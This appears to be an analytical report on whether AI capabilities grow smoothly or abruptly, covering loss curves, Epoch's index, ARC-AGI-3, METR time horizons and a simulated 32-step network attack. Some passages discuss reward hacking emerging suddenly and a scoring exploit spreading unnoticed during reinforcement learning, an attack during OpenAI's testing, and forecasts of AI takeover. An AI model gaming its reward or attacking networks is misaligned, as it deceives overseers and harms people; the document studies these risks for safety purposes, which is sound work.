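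Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task from 500 small puzzles, some much more common than others. Their networks learned individual puzzles suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" compared how well Pythia models of different sizes predicted individual tokens in real text. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but for most tokens it improved at several. Under the paper's theory, most tokens must therefore depend on more than one skill. The paper acknowledges that a gradual process might be a simpler explanation, and that its assumption of discrete skills is probably its riskiest. It also used only one model at each size, so some of the jumps could be noise.

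Baherwani and colleagues used ten seeds per size, which partly addresses this last problem. During training, models did suddenly learn to continue a numbered list, one of the skills that Michaud and colleagues had identified.

The theory's numerical predictions are only approximate. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), it usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the theory to derive a scaling law for training repeatedly on limited text, assuming that repeating the same text does not create new rare skills.

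### When a jump shows in the average

An average over tokens, examples or seeds can rise smoothly while a single model learns one thing abruptly, so both sides of the dispute over emergent abilities can be right about different quantities. How a test's questions are related determines whether the jump also appears in the score.

If the questions in a benchmark need different skills, the score climbs gradually. If they all need one skill that the model lacks, the score jumps when the model learns it, and partial credit may not remove the jump. Multiple-choice exams may be an example, because a model that has not learned the format can fail every question even if it knows the answers. This could partly explain why the exam scores in Du and colleagues' experiments stayed at chance until pre-training loss reached a threshold.

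Neither side's explanation is complete. The choice of metric cannot account for jumps in the probability of the right token, or for training runs with different random seeds falling into separate groups by loss. The idea that an ability is absent below a certain model size and present above it doesn't fit well either, because models of the same size learn the ability at different times or not at all.

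### Abrupt gains from reinforcement learning

Abilities can also develop quickly in reinforcement learning. Nanda and colleagues cite a 2021 study of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and acquired many human chess concepts between training steps 10,000 and 30,000. They also cite Pan and colleagues (2022), who found that making a model as little as 30% larger could lead to reward hacking. This shows that bad behaviour can appear abruptly too, although the result concerns model size rather than time within a run.

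For language models, there is a simple reason to expect abrupt gains on individual problems. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful answers that the model has already produced, so progress is slow while success is rare. Suppose a model has two ways to tackle a problem, one that always works and one that never does, and training changes only how often it uses each. In the mathematical model that Barzdukas and colleagues used to study how rewards select a character, the push towards the successful method is proportional to:

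p × (1 − p)

Here p is how often the model uses that method. The push is 0.0099 when p is 1% and 0.25 when p is 50%. In this mathematical model, p takes about three and a half times as long to rise from 1% to 10% as from 10% to 90%. Some algorithms rescale rewards in ways that speed up the early stage, but progress still accelerates once success becomes more common.

Averaging over many problems would smooth out these rises, much as average loss does. This may be why researchers could forecast overall mathematics scores from early in a reinforcement learning run. Berti and colleagues also describe reasoning models shifting from following procedures to planning strategically under reinforcement learning, though such a shift need not be sudden.

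Cheating could spread in the same way. If a model exploits a flaw in the scoring in 1% of its attempts and earns more reward when it does, the exploit might stay rare for much of the run and then quickly spread to most attempts. The average reward would rise, just as it would if the model were getting better at the task. Developers would be more likely to notice the exploit if they read samples from early in the run, when about ten in a thousand attempts would use it.

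## Frontier models from 2023 to 2026

The public sees only the finished models that companies release every few months, not the checkpoints from training. Across the models released from 2023 to 2026, scores that combine many tests mostly rose gradually, but on some individual tests the best models went from near failure to near mastery within months.

### Epoch's index

No single benchmark can track several years of progress, because early models all score near zero if the test is hard, and later ones near 100% if it is easy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, therefore combines more than three dozen benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using at least four scores for each model. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places other models relative to these two. The table lists some of the models that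 set a new record.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A later estimate, with data up to the summer of 2026, puts the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch's figures differ slightly between editions, and another edition puts GPT-4 at 125.8.

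The closest thing to a jump came in late 2024. The record score rose by less than 4 points in the 15 months after GPT-4, then by almost 13 points in the next six months, in two steps of about 6 points each. Both came from OpenAI's first reasoning models, which were trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. No later step in Epoch's table up to August 2026 was much larger than 3 points. Astra then scored about 4.5 points more than Fable 5.

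These steps are small compared with the uncertainty in the index. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159.0 to 164.9, and the one for Fable 5 is almost the same. The interval for GPT-4 is wider, from 120.8 to 130.1, so the slow early slope is uncertain too. The data rule out one enormous leap between 2023 and 2026, but they are too imprecise to show whether scores rose at a constant rate or in small steps.

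### From 0.5% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then win. The score depends on whether the player wins and how few actions it needs. People can solve all the games. When ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, released it in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

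Both scores come from the Standard harness, which ARC Prize regards as the fair way to compare companies' models. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can retain from one move to the next. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. For example, if it discovers on its tenth move that a blue tile opens a door but doesn't write this down, it may have to discover it again.

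ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives results for a second harness, the Provider Adapter. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. Astra scored 99.9% with this harness on the same day.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
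| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including TNW's own reporters, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Much of the difference therefore doesn't reflect progress between the two models.

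A better harness also helped earlier models. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) attributes the gain to retaining Sol's reasoning and compressing its conversations. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 reached 99.95% with the company's harness, against an official score of 30.16%. The company has an interest in that result, and nobody appears to have confirmed it. If it is right, a model from July could already play the games, and part of the leap by September came from better note-keeping.

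Even so, the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is very large on a like-for-like measure. ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after learning to win. ARC Prize describes the pattern as close to binary, in that once a model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It also cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work.

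### How a steady index can produce a leap

The leap on ARC-AGI-3 does not contradict the steady index. Suppose a model's score on a test depends on its ECI in this way:

score = sigmoid( (ECI − 166) / 2 )

The number 166 is the ECI at which a model would score 50%, and the 2 sets how steeply the score rises around that point. Both numbers are illustrative and chosen to match the results, so this is not a forecast.

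| Model | Release | ECI | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Score from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 30.2% | 9.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 62.7% | 62% |

A gain of 12 points on the index, less than a year of progress at the recent rate, is enough to take a model from almost no marks to more than half of them. But the formula is badly wrong about Opus 5, which has almost the same ECI as Sol but scored nearly four times as much. It would have been hard to predict from the index alone which of the two would do better at these games, or by how much.

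Models also improved quickly at advanced mathematics. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 solved 88% of FrontierMath's hardest problems, whereas Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the end of 2025, had solved less than 10%. GPT-5.5, released in between, had already reached about 75%. Progress therefore looked more abrupt across Anthropic's models alone than across all companies' models.

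### Time horizons

METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can do. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR times people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. It then runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve:

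probability of success = sigmoid( b × log(h / t) )

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With b at 1 and a horizon of 4 hours, a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. A 4-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model can reliably do anything a person can do in 4 hours, or that the model itself works for 4 hours.

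| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The figures in minutes come from METR's (2026) January estimates, which predate a March correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In the January estimates, the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Later estimates are closer to four months. One of these, from the UK AI Security Institute, is 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time.

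METR considers horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its suite had too few tasks that long, so the curve has to extend beyond most of the data. If b is 1 and a model completes 80% of eight-hour tasks, its estimated horizon is 32 hours. At 85%, the estimate would be 45 hours. A few lucky runs could make that difference, and only testing the model on longer tasks could show which estimate was closer.

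The trend is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another. This makes sense, since doubling every task's length doubles every horizon but leaves the time between doublings the same. A percentage error that grew with task length would change the doubling time, for example if METR had hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test for that with the available data.

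Some of the smoothness may come from the method. *How to game the METR plot* argues that once METR assumes this kind of curve, a model that solves one more task than its predecessor will almost certainly appear to continue the trend. METR also tends to add only models it expects to advance the frontier. The chart is therefore better evidence of rapid growth in horizons than of even growth.

### Tests and real work

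*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with a new suite that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities still follow an exponential trend but that models are weaker when a task calls for judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

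Agents also do worse on work inside companies than the benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents still failed more than half the time on these tasks, which are much shorter than the horizon of 16 hours or more that METR had estimated for Mythos Preview in the spring. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models.

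Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. He finds that the time horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks, measured at the stricter standard of 80% success, grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index.

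This is a serious objection to treating a 16-hour horizon as the ability to do two days of someone's job, but it is not evidence of sudden progress. On OpenAI's tasks, success roughly doubled or tripled in seven months, from a low level. Performance on real work seems to lag behind benchmark performance and, if anything, to change more gradually.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. This task bears directly on the dispute over metrics because it can be scored by the number of steps completed or by whether the model finishes. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs.

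Counting only finished attacks, the best result went from zero to 30% with one new model. This is the kind of jump that Schaeffer and colleagues attribute to strict scoring, because an attack that needs every step to succeed resembles a long answer marked by exact match. If the steps were independent and equally hard, small gains on each would have a large effect on the whole:

| Success on each step | Attacks finished |
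|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 97% | 38% |
| 99% | 72% |

Under the same assumption, and if a run ends at the first step the model fails, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps corresponds to a success rate of roughly 95.3% per step. The other model's record of finishing 3 runs in 10 corresponds to about 96.3%. An improvement of one percentage point per step could therefore explain why one model had never finished and the other finished three times.

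But at 95.3%, Opus 4.6 should already have finished about 21% of its runs, and it would have had only about a 9% chance of finishing none of ten. This suggests, though not conclusively, that the steps are not equally hard. Opus 4.6 may usually have got stuck at one difficult step that Mythos Preview could sometimes get past. Ten runs are also too few to measure Mythos Preview's success rate precisely, which could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

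It is doubtful for other reasons too that the steps are independent. What a model learns in one step can help with several later ones, and a wrong belief about the network can make them all fail. An agent can also notice that a step has failed and try again, so a model that is better at recovering from mistakes would do better on every step. In that case, a real improvement in one general skill would have caused the jump, and the metric would only have made that improvement look larger.

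The metric argument therefore explains how a modest improvement could produce this result, but it does not show that the improvement was modest. Counting steps at least gave a warning by showing that Opus 4.6 could already get halfway through an attack it never finished.

### Two readings of Mythos Preview

People disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was a leap. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims made for language models, pointed out that it was close to the existing trend on Epoch's index. The UK AI Security Institute found it above the trend on cyber tasks.

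Both can be right, because the index covers so many skills. In a plain average of 40 tests, a rise of 40 percentage points on one test moves the average by a single point. Epoch's method is more complicated but has the same limitation. Marcus's reading is good evidence that Mythos Preview was not a sudden leap in general ability, but weak evidence about whether it was a sudden leap in hacking.

METR's result doesn't distinguish between them. If horizons double every four months, the trend would rise from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to about 17 hours two months later. A result of "at least 16 hours" is consistent with a model on that trend or far above it.

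### Whether safeguards can keep pace

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike expects AI systems that can do alignment research as well as people to arrive through a series of small improvements to existing models, "a transition that looks pretty continuous". Developers can then improve their safeguards step by step along with the models. This works only if each new model is similar enough to the last that the old safeguards mostly hold, tests reveal where they fail, and developers have time to fix them before the next model arrives.

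Epoch's index supports the first condition for general ability, and OpenAI's figures support it for research. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests is roughly how such a process should work. But the attack on Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's own testing, partly through a model it had never released, and a smooth series of public releases doesn't protect against what happens before a release.

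Time is the weaker point, because continuous growth can still be too fast. Suppose developers need six months to build and test a new safeguard. By the time it is ready, models will be able to handle tasks 1.8 times as long if horizons double every seven months, 2.8 times as long if they double every four months, and about 4 times as long if they double every 89 days. Leike himself warns that as AI takes over more of AI research, capabilities might improve much more rapidly and leave little time to work out how to align superintelligence.

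METR reported in November 2026 that this may have begun. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. One of Anthropic's founders agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

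The published data points are not enough to tell whether the change was a jump or an acceleration. In the forum post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph for Anthropic's models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fitted the data quite well. METR had rejected a jump alone. The distinction matters for safeguards because a steeper slope leaves developers less time before every later model, while they need to recover from a jump only once.

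Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, is no longer confident that incremental fixes will come quickly enough. *Quickly, There’s No Time* reports that he considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months and wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better. The post is alarmed in tone, but it suggests that some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than one possibility. Mother Jones likewise describes the shortest forecasts as outliers even among people who worry about existential risk.

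A smooth average can also hide a jump in one skill. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives a harmless example from November 2026. On a coding benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, compared with 56.3% for Fable 5.1, released about two months earlier. On a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, the score rose from 27.6% to 64.9%, and the improvement reportedly extended to tasks the model had never explicitly trained on. Safeguards designed for Fable 5.1's robot skills would have been out of date one version later.

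The same problem affects proposals to regulate the pace of AI by a single number. *AI #196* reports that OpenAI published its models' perplexity over time and proposed it as such a measure. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the pre-training loss, so, like the loss, it can fail to show abrupt changes in particular skills. It also leaves out everything a model learns later from reinforcement learning, including most of what separated o1 from its predecessors. To get early warning of a dangerous skill, developers have to test for that skill directly, give partial credit, and use a harness at least as good as the one an attacker could build.
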